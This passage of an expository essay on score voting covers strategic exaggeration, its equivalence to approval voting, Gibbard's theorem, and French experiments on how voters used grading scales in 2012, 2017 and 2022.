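The sincere ballot of 10, 8 and 0 is a mixture of ballots that use only 10s and 0s. If all 55 voters cast it, they give A 550 points and B 440. They would produce the same totals if 44 of them gave 10 to both A and B and the other 11 gave 10 to A alone. With three candidates and a scale from 0 to 10, there are 1,331 possible ballots, but only six are extremal, meaning that they give 10 to one or two candidates and 0 to the rest. Replacing each 10 with a 1 turns these into the extremal ballots of approval voting.

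Núñez and Laslier prove that two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same apart from a change of scale. This means that every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about ties. In an equilibrium, each voter casts the best ballot she can given her beliefs, and the result is consistent with those beliefs.

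The proof starts with a group of like-minded voters who all cast a mixed ballot in equilibrium. Because each point has a constant value, this ballot is worth the average of the extremal ballots that make it up. If one of those were worth more than the average, the voters would have cast it instead, so they must all be worth the same. The group can therefore split up among the extremal ballots in the right proportions without any member doing worse. Each candidate's total stays the same, so no other voter has a reason to change ballots. Finally, multiplying every grade by 10 changes neither the winner nor which ballot is best.

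It follows that score voting with any finite number of grades is strategically equivalent to approval voting. Cumulative voting, in which a voter divides a limited number of points among the candidates, is likewise equivalent to a single vote. If she has two points, giving one each to A and B is a mixture of giving both to A and giving both to B, so she may as well put both on one candidate. Approval voting is not equivalent to a single vote, because it lets her fully support both A and B, which no mixture of single votes can do.

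Dhillon and Mertens expected voters to do the same under relative utilitarianism, their rule that scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. They wrote that, except perhaps in very small groups, voters would see that they have the most effect by giving every option a 0 or a 1.

The equivalence between score voting and approval voting applies only when every voter is strategic. Even then, the two systems could elect different candidates, because an election can have more than one equilibrium and voters might reach a different one under each system.

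### The election with 100 voters after exaggeration

In the sincere version of the 55/45 election, B had 755 points, A had 550 and C had 450. Suppose a poll reports these totals, so everyone expects a contest between A and B. The 55 voters who prefer A lower B from 8 to 0. The 45 who prefer B to A raise B from 7 to 10 and keep C, their favourite, at 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 55 voters | 10 | 0 | 0 |
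| Each of 45 voters | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 450 |

A, the Condorcet winner, now wins by 100 points. The grades no longer show that A's supporters like B or that the other 45 voters prefer C to B.

B's lead under sincere voting was unstable, because news of it gave A's supporters a reason to lower B's grade. A's new lead is stable. If everyone expects A to come first, the most likely ties all involve A. The 55 therefore still want to give B a 0, and the 45 still want to give a 10 to anyone who might beat A. Laslier proves more generally that, under his assumptions, strategic approval voting elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

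The winner can change even if only some A supporters exaggerate. B starts 205 points ahead, and each A supporter who lowers B to 0 reduces that lead by 8. If the 45 B supporters stay sincere, A wins 550 to 547 when 26 of the 55 A supporters do this. If the 45 raise B to 10, B's lead grows to 340, and A needs 43 of the 55 to win.

No single voter could change this result, since she can take only 8 points off a lead of 205. She still has a reason to exaggerate because there is a small chance that the real election will be much closer than the poll. In theory, even a tiny chance is enough, since an extreme ballot has no downside for her, but many real voters still use middle grades.

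### Small groups

In a committee, the tenth point a voter gives a candidate need not be worth as much as the first. Suppose a voter prefers A, then B, then C, and has worked out that the other members' scores add up to either 10 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, or 0 for A, 11 for B and 12 for C. If she gives 10 to A and 0 to the others, A wins in the first case but C wins in the second. If she gives 10 to both A and B and 0 to C, B wins in both. If she scores them 10, 5 and 0, A wins in the first case and B wins in the second, the best possible result for her in each.

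This example is adapted from Smith (2005), *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, with the scale changed. The voter's 5 for B is a hedge, low enough not to stop A from winning in one case and high enough to lift B over C in the other. It works because she has narrowed the possibilities to two. In a large election, where narrow leads of every size are about equally likely, raising B from 0 to 5 gives her half the benefit and half the harm of raising B to 10.

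Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters, a scale from 0 to 2 and random tie-breaks:

| Voters | Utilities for A, B, C | Grades for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Two | 0, 6, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| One | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 2 |
| One | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2 or 0, 2, 2, each with a one-in-three chance |

Before either of the two voters who like B best casts her ballot, A has 6 points, C has 5, and B is equally likely to have 2, 3 or 4. She gives B the top grade and must choose a grade for C. If she gives C a 2, C always wins, which is worth 1 to her. If she gives C a 0, her average is also 1, because A wins two times out of three and ties with B the third time. If she gives C a 1, A and C tie two times out of three and all three candidates tie the third time. This is worth 10/9 on average, so the middle grade is strictly better for her than either extreme.

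This equilibrium survives small mistakes by the other voters, but it seems rather delicate, because the last voter has to choose at random among three ballots she likes equally. Núñez and Laslier reply that her random choice isn't essential, because the other voters could face the same problem if they were unsure of her preferences.

Even when a voter does best by giving a middle grade, that grade may not be her honest one. Smith simulated a three-voter election in which one opponent's ballot was known and the other's was completely random. The third voter's utilities for A, B and C were 1, 0.832 and 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of the grades he tried for B was 0.58, which gave an expected utility of 0.851. The honest grade of 0.83 gave 0.844, and the two extremes gave about 0.835 and 0.836. So a committee member who avoids the extremes to appear sincere may still be grading strategically.

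In a similar simulation with four voters, the best middle grade beat the better extreme by only about 0.004, compared with 0.015 for three voters. Smith also changed the utilities and the known ballot, so the extra voter may not explain the whole drop. A voter who knows all the other ballots also has no need to hedge. She can give 10 to the best candidate she is able to elect and to everyone she likes better, and 0 to the rest. *Overstating*, an earlier working paper by Núñez and Laslier, reports that adding grades has little effect on the set of possible winners, even in small electorates.

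### Exaggerating and reversing

Exaggeration can tie candidates a voter prefers differently, but it doesn't reverse their order. A voter who lowers B from 8 to 0 still doesn't grade C, whom she likes less, above B.

With three candidates, she never needs to do this. Extra points for her favourite can change the result only by making her favourite win, so she can safely give the top grade. For the same reason, she can give her least favourite the bottom grade. The third candidate's grade then has to fall between those two. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, a page on Smith's website, gives this proof and shows that it doesn't extend to four candidates.

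Suppose a voter prefers p to q, q to r and r to s, with utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0. She believes that the only likely ties are between p and q and between r and s. She should give p 10 and q 0 in case the first two tie, and r 10 and s 0 in case the last two do. She therefore gives r ten points more than q, although she much prefers q.

The page traces this kind of example to the political scientist Steven Brams and illustrates it with a story. Two liberal candidates have nearly equal support, and so do two conservative candidates. Rain on election day will keep either liberal or conservative voters at home, but nobody knows which. A voter who reverses her order can influence both possible contests, while one who gives 10 to her first three candidates, or only to her favourite, can influence only one. If the two contests are equally likely and matter equally to her, the reversed ballot is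 worth about twice as much.

The example depends on the other ties being very rare. The voter would have 9 units at stake in a tie between p and r, but only 1 in a tie between p and q. Suppose the two likely ties are equally probable and all the others are equally rare. With these utilities, she no longer has a reason to reverse once each rare tie is more than one-seventeenth as likely as each likely one.

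Reversals can also arise when an outsider can win only if the polls are badly wrong about everyone, because he might then tie with any of the other candidates. A voter may do best to give him 0 because he is worse than the average of the others, even if she gives 10 to somebody she likes less. Laslier's voters never do this, because under his rule they compare each outsider only with the expected winner.

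The same page estimates how often such reversals would happen. The simulated voters had random utilities and compared each candidate with the average of those more likely to win. In these simulations, 2.9% of voters reversed part of their order with four candidates, 7.3% with five and 29.9% with ten. The page calls these situations quite rare, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for ten candidates. In simulations with four and five candidates, however, allowing reversals changed the electorate's total utility by only about one part in a thousand.

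The Borda count distorts preferences much more than score voting does. In one of Smith's examples, a voter's utilities for five candidates are 40, 60, 25, 75 and 10, and the polls rank the candidates in that order. Her honest Borda points are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0, but her best strategic ballot is 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2. Her favourite drops to second place, and her least favourite finishes ahead of two candidates she likes better. Under score voting, if she compares each candidate with the front-runner, she gives 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0. She gives equal scores to some candidates she values differently, but never scores a candidate above one she likes better.

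### Gibbard's theorem

Arrow's theorem does not apply to score voting because it covers only rules based on rankings. Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* quotes a 1979 paper in which Harsanyi pointed out that adding utilities satisfies all of Arrow's conditions by using information that Arrow's framework excludes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes it, Arrow's question is how to derive a collective ordering from people's preferences. It does not address whether people would report those preferences honestly.

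In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), the philosopher Allan Gibbard took up that problem by studying game forms. A game form is any procedure in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine an outcome. The action could be naming one candidate, ranking all of them or grading each from 0 to 10. An action is a dominant strategy for someone if no other action would serve her better, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard proved that a game form can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, regardless of their utilities, only if one person dictates the outcome or at most two outcomes are possible.

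Because the theorem covers any kind of action, finer grades can't get around it. Take the voter with utilities of 10, 8 and 0 again, and consider two sets of totals from the other voters:

| Other voters' totals | A | B | C | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 500 | 505 | 400 | Give A 10 and B less than 5, so that A wins |
| Second case | 400 | 500 | 505 | Give C 0 and B more than 5, so that B wins |

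She can't grade B both below 5 and above 5, so she has to guess which case she is in. She would face the same kind of dilemma on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

With only two candidates, a voter's dominant strategy is to give the top score to the one she prefers and the bottom score to the other, but these scores may not be sincere. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, describe a citizen who thinks both candidates are quite good and would honestly grade them 8 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. She grades them 10 and 1 instead to give her favourite the best chance of winning.

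Dasgupta and Maskin also prove a result that is more damaging to the measurement of intensity. It covers rules that treat all voters alike and almost always produce a single winner without using chance. If no group of voters can ever gain by misreporting its preferences under such a rule, the winner can depend only on how voters rank the candidates.

A voting rule that always makes honesty the best policy has to ignore the strength of people's preferences, which is the information score voting is meant to collect, unless it uses something like chance or payments. Suppose the strength of people's preferences changes but nobody's ranking does. Make the change one group at a time, where everyone in a group has the same ranking, and suppose that at some step the winner switches from x to y. If the group prefers y, its members would have gained by reporting the new strengths when they really had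 the old ones. If they prefer x, they would gain by reporting the old strengths when they really have the new ones. Either way someone has a reason to lie, so under a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie, the winner can't change.

Neither result shows that score voting is worse than other rules. Gibbard's theorem applies to ranked ballots too, and it doesn't show how often voters will face a dilemma or how much they would gain from strategy. Score voting differs mainly in how easy the strategy is to find. A voter has to predict the order in which candidates will drop out to manipulate some ranked rules, but she only needs a rough idea of who the leading candidates are to exaggerate on a score ballot. Niemi complained in 1984 (quoted by Laslier) that approval voting "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically", because it gives a voter several sincere ballots to choose from.

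### Ninety-eight voters against one

An extreme ballot counts the same whether the voter is strategic or has strong feelings. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, imagines 99 voters and a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety-eight of them score A one point above B, say 71 to 70. The last voter gives A a 0 and B a 100. B wins by 6,960 points to 6,958, although 98 voters prefer A.

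If every point measures the same amount of utility and everyone is sincere, B's victory is the right result for a utilitarian. The last voter gains 100 units, and the others lose 98 between them. Darlington accepts that B might seem a reasonable winner if strategy is ignored. But a voter who preferred B by a single point and wanted to help B as much as possible would cast the same ballot, and B's victory would then be a net loss of 97 units for the electorate.

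With only two candidates, a voter who has a mild preference and no strategic intent will still give one candidate 100 and the other 0 if they normalise their scores. The same ballot can therefore come from a voter with an intense preference, a strategic voter, or one who is only normalising.

A would have won if just three of the 98 had rated A two points above B instead of one. If one of them had given A 100 and B 0, A would have won by 97 points. But those ballots would have overstated how much the voters cared. If everyone gave their preferred candidate 100 and the other 0, A would win by 9,800 to 100, and the totals would reflect only how many people preferred each candidate.

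Darlington also simulated a less extreme election with 999 voters spread along a political spectrum. A stood at the centre and B a little to one side, so 551 voters preferred A and 448 preferred B. Sincere voters graded each candidate at 10 minus the candidate's distance from them. A won when everyone voted sincerely, but nine of B's supporters, less than 1% of the electorate, changed the result by giving B the highest grade that anyone had sincerely used and A the lowest.

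This figure depends heavily on how the sincere voters graded. The candidates were only 0.257 apart, so no sincere voter's two grades could differ by more than that, while each exaggerating voter graded them about 3.3 points apart. If the sincere voters had normalised their grades, each would already have used the full range, and nobody could have gained by exaggerating. Score voting is therefore most vulnerable when sincere voters use small gaps to report small differences, which is also when their grades are most informative about intensity.

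Officials can't solve this by discounting ballots that look exaggerated. In the election with 99 voters, they would have to reduce the weight of the last ballot, but its voter might really have had 100 times as much at stake as anyone else.

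## How real voters use the scale

French researchers have asked people to grade presidential candidates just after casting their official votes, to see whether voters use only the top and bottom grades. Most of these people used middle grades, and on longer scales many gave no candidate the top grade. But their grades depended on which numbers the ballot offered, and the grades did not count toward the election result.

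### Three scales in 2012

On 22 April 2012, during the first round of the French presidential election, Baujard and colleagues invited the 4,319 people who voted at five polling stations to try other voting rules, and 2,340 accepted. Each participant cast an approval ballot on the ten candidates and then graded them on a second scale, which depended on the town. The scale was 0, 1, 2 in Saint-Étienne; −1, 0, 1 in Louvigny, a small town near Caen; and 0 to 20, like marks in French schools, in Strasbourg. The researchers asked people to treat these ballots as real votes rather than an opinion survey.

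The volunteers were not typical of French voters. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports that 41% of them said they had voted for François Hollande, the Socialist who became president, compared with 29% of voters nationally. The researchers therefore kept only the 1,294 ballots from people who gave a usable answer about their official vote, and weighted them to match the national result. In Strasbourg, a ballot from a supporter of the Green candidate Eva Joly counted 0.29 times, while one from a supporter of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen counted 4.67 times, so the Strasbourg figures for Le Pen's voters rest on few people.

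A voter's two ballots were nearly always consistent in how they ordered the candidates. They conflicted if she gave a candidate she hadn't approved a higher grade than one she had. This happened with 3.8% of voters in Saint-Étienne, 3.4% in Louvigny and 8.9% in Strasbourg. Strasbourg's 21-grade scale allowed more chances for a conflict, and most of the conflicts there were slight. A few in the other towns were simple mistakes, such as mixing up the columns.

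### The calibration problem

The distances between grades were much less stable than the order. Voters have to decide how to turn their preferences into numbers on a particular scale, which Baujard and colleagues call the "calibration problem". In theory, the scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 are interchangeable, because adding 1 to every grade changes neither the gaps between candidates nor the winner. But when the researchers added 1 to the grades from Louvigny, which used the first scale, the average was 0.82, compared with 0.56 in Saint-Étienne, which used the second.

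The difference varied a lot between candidates, as these six show:

| | Average on 0, 1, 2 | Average on −1, 0, 1 (plus 1) | Top grades on 0, 1, 2 | Top grades on −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 0.94 | 1.14 | 36.3% | 39.8% |
| Bayrou | 0.91 | 1.11 | 26.1% | 30.0% |
| Sarkozy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| Le Pen | 0.67 | 0.66 | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| Joly | 0.46 | 0.83 | 8.0% | 20.4% |
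| Cheminade | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.5% | 3.3% |

Hollande came first on every scale. Le Pen's average hardly changed between the 0, 1, 2 scale and the −1, 0, 1 scale, but she dropped from fifth to eighth because Joly and two other minor candidates rose past her. Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, came last on both scales, but his average was four times as high on −1, 0, 1.

Part of this comes from a flaw in the design. The researchers counted a blank as 0 on both scales, which is the bottom grade on 0, 1, 2 but the middle grade on −1, 0, 1. A candidate whom every voter left blank would average 0 on both scales, but a 0 on the second is equivalent to a 1 on the first. On many ballots, the researchers couldn't tell whether a 0 was a grade or a missing answer, so they couldn't correct for this afterwards.

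Two of them, Baujard and Igersheim, had anticipated this problem when planning an earlier experiment in 2007. In *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (2010), they describe choosing the scale 0, 1, 2 over −1, 0, 1 partly because counting blanks as 0 on the second scale could favour, or even elect, a candidate nobody knew. They also disliked the idea of a president with a negative average. When the −1, 0, 1 scale was used in 2012, only Hollande, the centrist François Bayrou and the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon averaged above zero.

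But blanks can't explain the extra top grades, because a voter has to tick a box to give one. Joly received the top grade from 8% of voters in Saint-Étienne and 20% in Louvigny. In Louvigny, 73% of voters gave the top grade to every candidate they approved, while in Saint-Étienne, 53% gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they approved. This is probably because 1 is the only positive number on Louvigny's scale of −1, 0, 1, so voters who want to support a candidate at all tend to use it. Saint-Étienne's scale lets them give a 2 for strong support and a 1 for weaker support.

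Many voters also seem to avoid negative numbers unless they really reject a candidate. Baujard and colleagues cite survey research from 1991 that found a similar pattern. People rating their success in life avoided the bottom of a scale that started below zero, perhaps because they took a negative number to mean failure and would have taken a 0 at the bottom to mean only a lack of success.

No simple conversion would make the two scales produce the same ranking. The researchers calculated that the top grade on the −1, 0, 1 scale would have to be worth 7.5 points instead of 1 to put Le Pen back above all the minor candidates. But Bayrou, who had come second on both scales, would then drop to fourth.

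Making the scale longer had less effect. When Baujard and colleagues sorted the Strasbourg marks into three equal bands, 60% fell in the lowest, 23% in the middle and 17% in the highest. In Saint-Étienne, where voters could give 0, 1 or 2, the shares were 61%, 22% and 17%. About two-thirds of the marks on the longer scale were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the researchers suggest that nine grades would suit most voters better than 21. Even with 21 grades, 9% of the consistent ballots gave the same mark to a candidate the voter approved and one she did not, so approving a candidate may mean more than placing him above a certain mark.

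### A better test in 2017

In the 2012 comparison, differences between scales could also have reflected differences between towns, since each town used only one of the longer scales. At the next presidential election, on 23 April 2017, the researchers handed out ballots with different scales at random within the same polling stations. They also counted every blank as the lowest grade and printed this rule on the ballot. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, in Normandy, 661 people took part, and in Strasbourg 1,016 did, more than half of those who voted at these stations. They were part of a larger project that drew 6,358 people at polling stations and 37,739 online, according to *Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election*.

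Baujard and colleagues argue that most voters understood the new rule that a blank counted as the bottom grade, though a voter who missed it might have left a blank to show that she had no opinion. Counting blanks as the middle grade instead would have raised Le Pen's score dramatically. Few French voters had no opinion of Le Pen, so many of those blanks were probably deliberate bottom grades.

The researchers divided the 11 candidates by how voters who did not approve them graded them. "Popular" candidates often got a middle grade from these voters, while "polarising" ones nearly always got the lowest. The other six were minor candidates with no real chance of winning. These are the average grades in Strasbourg, with 1 added on the two scales that start at −1:

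| | Type | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | Popular | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Hamon | Popular | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Macron | Popular | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Fillon | Polarising | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Le Pen | Polarising | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Poutou | Minor | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Arthaud | Minor | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
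| Lassalle | Minor | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Dupont-Aignan | Minor | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Asselineau | Minor | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Cheminade | Minor | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

All six minor candidates did better when the scale included −1, and every gain was statistically significant at the 5% level except Nicolas Dupont-Aignan's small one on the four-grade scales. The polarising candidates' averages did not change significantly. Among the popular candidates, Benoît Hamon gained on both scales and Mélenchon only on the longer one.

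For the four minor candidates who stood in both 2012 and 2017, including −1 in a three-grade scale raised average scores by about 0.37 points in 2012 and about 0.20 in 2017. Blanks may therefore have produced nearly half of the 2012 effect, although the two groups of voters also differed in other ways. The rest seems to be a real reluctance to give −1. Among voters who did not approve a minor candidate, a smaller share gave him −1 on the scale with negatives than gave him 0 on the scale without them. With Le Pen and the conservative François Fillon, the vast majority chose the lowest grade whatever its label.

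The labels could have changed the winner. Mélenchon had the highest average on the 0, 1, 2 scale, and Hamon had the highest on the −1, 0, 1 scale. Both leads were small and different voters used each scale, so this may be chance, but it shows that a small effect from the labels could decide a close race. A −1 option would also hurt divisive candidates more than unknown ones. Some reformers would welcome that, but it happens partly because voters are reluctant to give a −1 to candidates they know nothing about.

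In Hérouville, everyone cast an approval ballot, then 350 people graded from 0 to 3 and 311 from 0 to 5. If voters just stretched the same opinions over a longer scale, the share of grades in its upper half would stay the same. It did, at 23% of approval votes, 22% of grades on the 0-to-3 scale and 23% on the 0-to-5 scale. Average scores also changed little for most candidates. The table shows them as a fraction of the top grade, averaged within each group:

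| | Approval | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (three candidates) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Polarising (two) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Minor but fairly well known (three) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minor and little known (three) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The little-known candidates scored roughly twice as high on the 0-to-5 scale as under approval voting. A voter who would never approve Cheminade may still give him a point or two. The popular candidates scored slightly lower, because voters who approved them often gave them less than a 5. These shifts narrow the gap between popular and little-known candidates, but here the gap was so wide that no little-known candidate came close to winning.

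### How many voters exaggerate

If all the Hérouville voters had been strategic, nearly all their ballots would have contained only top and bottom grades. Only 11.7% did on the 0-to-3 scale and 4.5% on the 0-to-5 scale. Strategic voters might not bother to exaggerate about candidates who can't win, so Baujard and colleagues also looked at the five major candidates alone. The shares rose only to 18% and 8.7%.

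The low percentages themselves are stronger evidence of sincerity than the fall from 18% to 8.7%. Middle grades make up half of the 0 to 3 scale and two-thirds of the 0 to 5 scale, so a person who graded honestly on both would use more middle grades on the longer one.

Voters also gave middle grades to candidates whom a strategic voter would have rated at the top or bottom of the scale. Mélenchon, Hamon and Emmanuel Macron had the three highest scores in Hérouville, so a ballot was most likely to matter in a contest between them. On the 0-to-3 scale, voters who did not approve Macron gave him a middle grade 40% of the time, compared with 7% for Le Pen. Voters who approved Macron gave him a middle grade 44% of the time on that scale and 73% of the time on the 0-to-5 scale. Some of these voters may have been thinking of the national race, where Le Pen was a serious contender, but that would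 not have given them a reason to rate Macron below the maximum.

Many voters did not use the full range either. Nearly everyone gave somebody the lowest grade, but only 84% gave anyone a 3 on the 0-to-3 scale and 65% gave anyone a 5 on the 0-to-5 scale. In the 2012 Strasbourg data, only 2.9% of the weighted marks on the 0-to-20 scale were 20s. With ten candidates, that is an average of 0.29 per ballot, so at most 29% of the ballots included one. Voters who normalise their utilities, or exaggerate as much as they can, would always give their favourite the top grade. At least a third of the voters on the 0-to-5 scale, and most of those on the 0-to-20 scale, therefore did neither.

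These counts are an imperfect measure of honesty. They miss partial exaggeration, such as giving the main rival a 1 out of 5 when the voter's honest rating is a 4. They also classify as "strategic" any voter who honestly thinks every candidate is either excellent or terrible. But they do rule out the possibility that most voters cast the theoretically optimal ballot.

### Unequal influence

Sincere voters who hold back from the top score lose influence. On a 0-to-5 scale, a voter who gives her favourite a 3 and everyone else a 0 has 60% as much influence in that candidate's favour as a voter who gives a 5. Suppose 60 voters give A a 3 and B a 0, while 40 voters give B a 5 and A a 0. B wins by 200 points to 180. Under approval voting, A would have won by 60 to 40.

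Baujard and colleagues argue that longer scales make this worse. Under approval voting, everyone who approves one candidate and not another has the same effect on the contest between those two. With more grades, more voters stop short of the top grade, and strategic voters gain weight relative to those who use the ballot to express a view. They conclude that longer scales undermine the principle that each vote should count equally.

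One reply is that these voters choose to have less influence. Baujard and colleagues quote Sylvain Spinelli, the president of a French association that promotes grading from −2 to 2. He compares a voter who avoids the extremes to someone "abstaining just a bit" and leaving the decision to others. If a person doesn't care much who wins, score voting is meant to give her a smaller say.

This works if the voter knows how her grades affect the result. Spinelli admits that voters could confuse the ballot with school marking, where teachers have no reason to give mostly extreme marks. Someone who thinks no politician deserves 20 out of 20 may still care a great deal about keeping one of them out of office. Her low top mark then reflects a strict standard, but it affects the count in the same way as weak concern would.

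In the Hérouville data, people used the scale unequally, and more so when it was longer. This doesn't show that the people with the most influence were voting strategically, because a voter who sincerely gives a 5 to a candidate she adores also gets full weight.

### Experiments with money at stake

Laboratory experiments can avoid some of this uncertainty by paying people according to who wins, so researchers know what each voter wants. *La question du vote* (Baujard, Igersheim and Laslier, 2016) describes a design in which 21 people elect one of five candidates, who stand at points 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each voter has a position on the line and receives 20 euros minus one euro for each point between her and the winner. A voter at 12 gets 14 euros if the candidate at 6 wins. The group votes four or five times under the same rule and hears the result after each vote.

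*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten et al., 2010) found that a rational-choice model predicted individual approval ballots very well in experiments. Voters tended to approve candidates they preferred to the likely winner. The same model did badly under two-round voting, where working out the best vote is much harder. There, voters relied on simple rules of thumb. Under a system of ranked ballots with transfers, they voted sincerely.

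*Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2016) compares a paid experiment using several grading scales with the 2012 polling-station data. The paid participants used the different scales in similar ways, unlike the voters in 2012. This suggests that the reluctance to give −1 has to do with real candidates rather than the number itself.

But strictly rational voting was not the norm in the laboratory either. The researchers could explain departures from it at the polling stations by people's wish to express themselves. That explanation is much less convincing when people are grading points on a line, and the researchers left the laboratory behaviour unexplained. Hedging might account for some of it, since a middle grade can be the best choice in a group as small as 21 voters, but the gains are usually tiny. Middle grades were less common in the laboratory,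 however. *Some annoying grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Lebon and Igersheim, 2019) notes that voters use them even more in real settings than in controlled ones.

Practice and information also seem to matter. In the paid approval elections, the candidate in the centre won half of all 45 elections but 61% of those held last in each series. The sample is small, but the increase is consistent with people learning from earlier results. In another paid experiment, described in a review by Baujard and colleagues, groups of three chose among four options by Borda count. One member of each group could get a better result by ranking her second choice lower than she really placed it. Only about 13% of these members voted strategically when they knew the others' preferences, compared with about 50% when they knew how the others had voted. Real voters never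 know exactly how everyone else has voted, though polls give them some information.

### Reasons to stay sincere

The chance that one ballot decides a national election is almost zero. Economists have long puzzled over why people vote at all, since the expected benefit is far too small to justify the trip. Many people must go to the polls for reasons other than changing the result, and those reasons may also affect how they fill in the ballot.

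A voter loses even less by voting sincerely than by not voting. In the earlier calculation of pivot probabilities, the A supporter who votes sincerely gives up about 15% of the benefit of voting, which is already close to zero. Even a slight preference for saying what she thinks would outweigh that loss.

The French ballots suggest that many people have such a preference. Baujard and colleagues interpret the missing top grades as a judgement that no candidate deserved one. These voters seem to use grades to express how close each candidate comes to their own views. They would still have this motive in a binding election, because a binding vote also lets them express this.

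Effort is a less convincing explanation, because exaggerating takes little calculation and the laboratory voters managed the equivalent reasoning under approval voting. But the laboratory voters had several rounds to learn, while most French participants were using the ballot for the first time. Baujard and Igersheim report that people in a 2007 trial at a university restaurant in Caen spent no more than three minutes on the whole process.

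School norms may also affect how voters grade. In France, 10 out of 20 is often the pass mark, and people who grew up with that scale know how to use it without thinking about strategy. Baujard and colleagues use this to explain some individual results from 2012. Nicolas Sarkozy, then president, got the top grade from 34% of voters on the 0, 1, 2 scale, but only 27% of his marks on the 0-to-20 scale fell in the top third. Discontented supporters may have given him a pass mark just above 10. These differences are not significant at the stricter 1% level, so the explanation is only a guess. If it is right, the norm that makes grades more sincere also makes them harder to compare with grades on another scale.

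### Votes that elected nobody

All the French participants knew that their grades would not count. A leaflet for the 2017 project, reproduced in Baujard and colleagues' 2019 slides, told voters in Crolles that the experiment had no effect on the official result. For a single voter, this differs little from the official vote, where her ballot also had almost no chance of changing the result. If people exaggerated only because of the tiny chance that their ballot would be decisive, making the vote binding would add very little pressure to exaggerate.

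The larger difference is that a binding election would change the advice and information voters receive. In 2012 and 2017, no party had an interest in telling its supporters to give every rival a 0. Baujard and colleagues expect that if a country adopted the rule, parties and the media would discuss how to use it and voters would become more strategic. Voters would also see the results of earlier score elections, and perhaps learn that they had lost one because they didn't exaggerate their scores.

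The participants had also just cast a vote that counted. Baujard and colleagues argue in their 2014 paper that strategic voting under the two-round system partly explains why the official ranking of the candidates differed from the rankings from graded ballots. If so, some people voted strategically on the official ballot and expressively on the experimental one a few minutes later. They may have graded sincerely only because they had already cast their official vote.

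The participants may also not represent all voters, since almost half of the people invited declined to take part and conservative voters were under-represented. Weighting the results by the official vote can correct the political balance, but it can't show how the people who declined would have graded. They may have been less interested in expressing themselves on a longer ballot.

Newer data allow a more direct check on exaggeration. In *Dataset Description*, Lebon, Baujard and colleagues describe an online survey of 1,972 people, recruited to represent the French population, in the ten days before the 2022 presidential election. About half (1,002) graded the candidates on a ballot from −1 to 4. The survey also asked everyone for their "sincere" opinion of each candidate from 0 to 20. Anyone can compare each voter's grades with her stated opinions to see whether she moved the main contenders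 further apart on the ballot. The comparison needs care because a blank counts as the lowest grade on the ballot but as no opinion on the 0-to-20 scale. People who have just graded the candidates may also try to be consistent the second time.

*Voter Autrement 2022* (2026) contains paper ballots from the same year, cast by 933 people at two Strasbourg polling stations. Marsilio's *Votare Altrimenti 2022* (2026) is a similar survey of 1,021 Italians just before their general election, and includes approval, ranked and score votes. These studies add a second country and samples that don't depend on who walks past an experimental polling booth, but their votes didn't count towards an election result either.

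Binding elections have so far provided little evidence of how voters use the scale. In 2014, Baujard and colleagues knew of no official election that used score voting in full. Their later work describes similar systems, such as the Latvian lists and some Swiss elections in which voters can approve up to a fixed number of candidates. According to *La question du vote*, the United Nations uses a form of approval voting to narrow the field for Secretary-General. Approval ballots can show where voters set the threshold for approval, but they have no middle grades, so they can't show whether voters would stop using them once the result counted. Latvia's ballots do have a middle grade, which voters give by leaving a name unmarked, but voters may also leave a name unmarked because they have no opinion of the candidate or don't want to go through the list.

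## What exaggeration costs the electorate

Most French voters exaggerated less than they could have, but voters in a binding election might behave differently. To measure the harm exaggeration would do, researchers need to know voters' true utilities, which real elections don't reveal. They therefore mostly use computer simulations, where they invent the voters and know what each one gains or loses from every result.

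### Bayesian regret and voter satisfaction efficiency

Smith measures the harm by Bayesian regret, the average amount of utility an electorate misses out on because it didn't elect its best candidate. A program calculates it in five steps:

1. Give each voter a utility for each candidate, either at random or based on their positions on political issues.
2. Turn the utilities into ballots. Sincere voters use only their utilities, while strategic voters also look at a simulated poll.
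3. Count the ballots under the chosen voting rule to find the winner.
4. Add up all the voters' utilities for the winner, and subtract this from the total for the candidate with the highest total utility.
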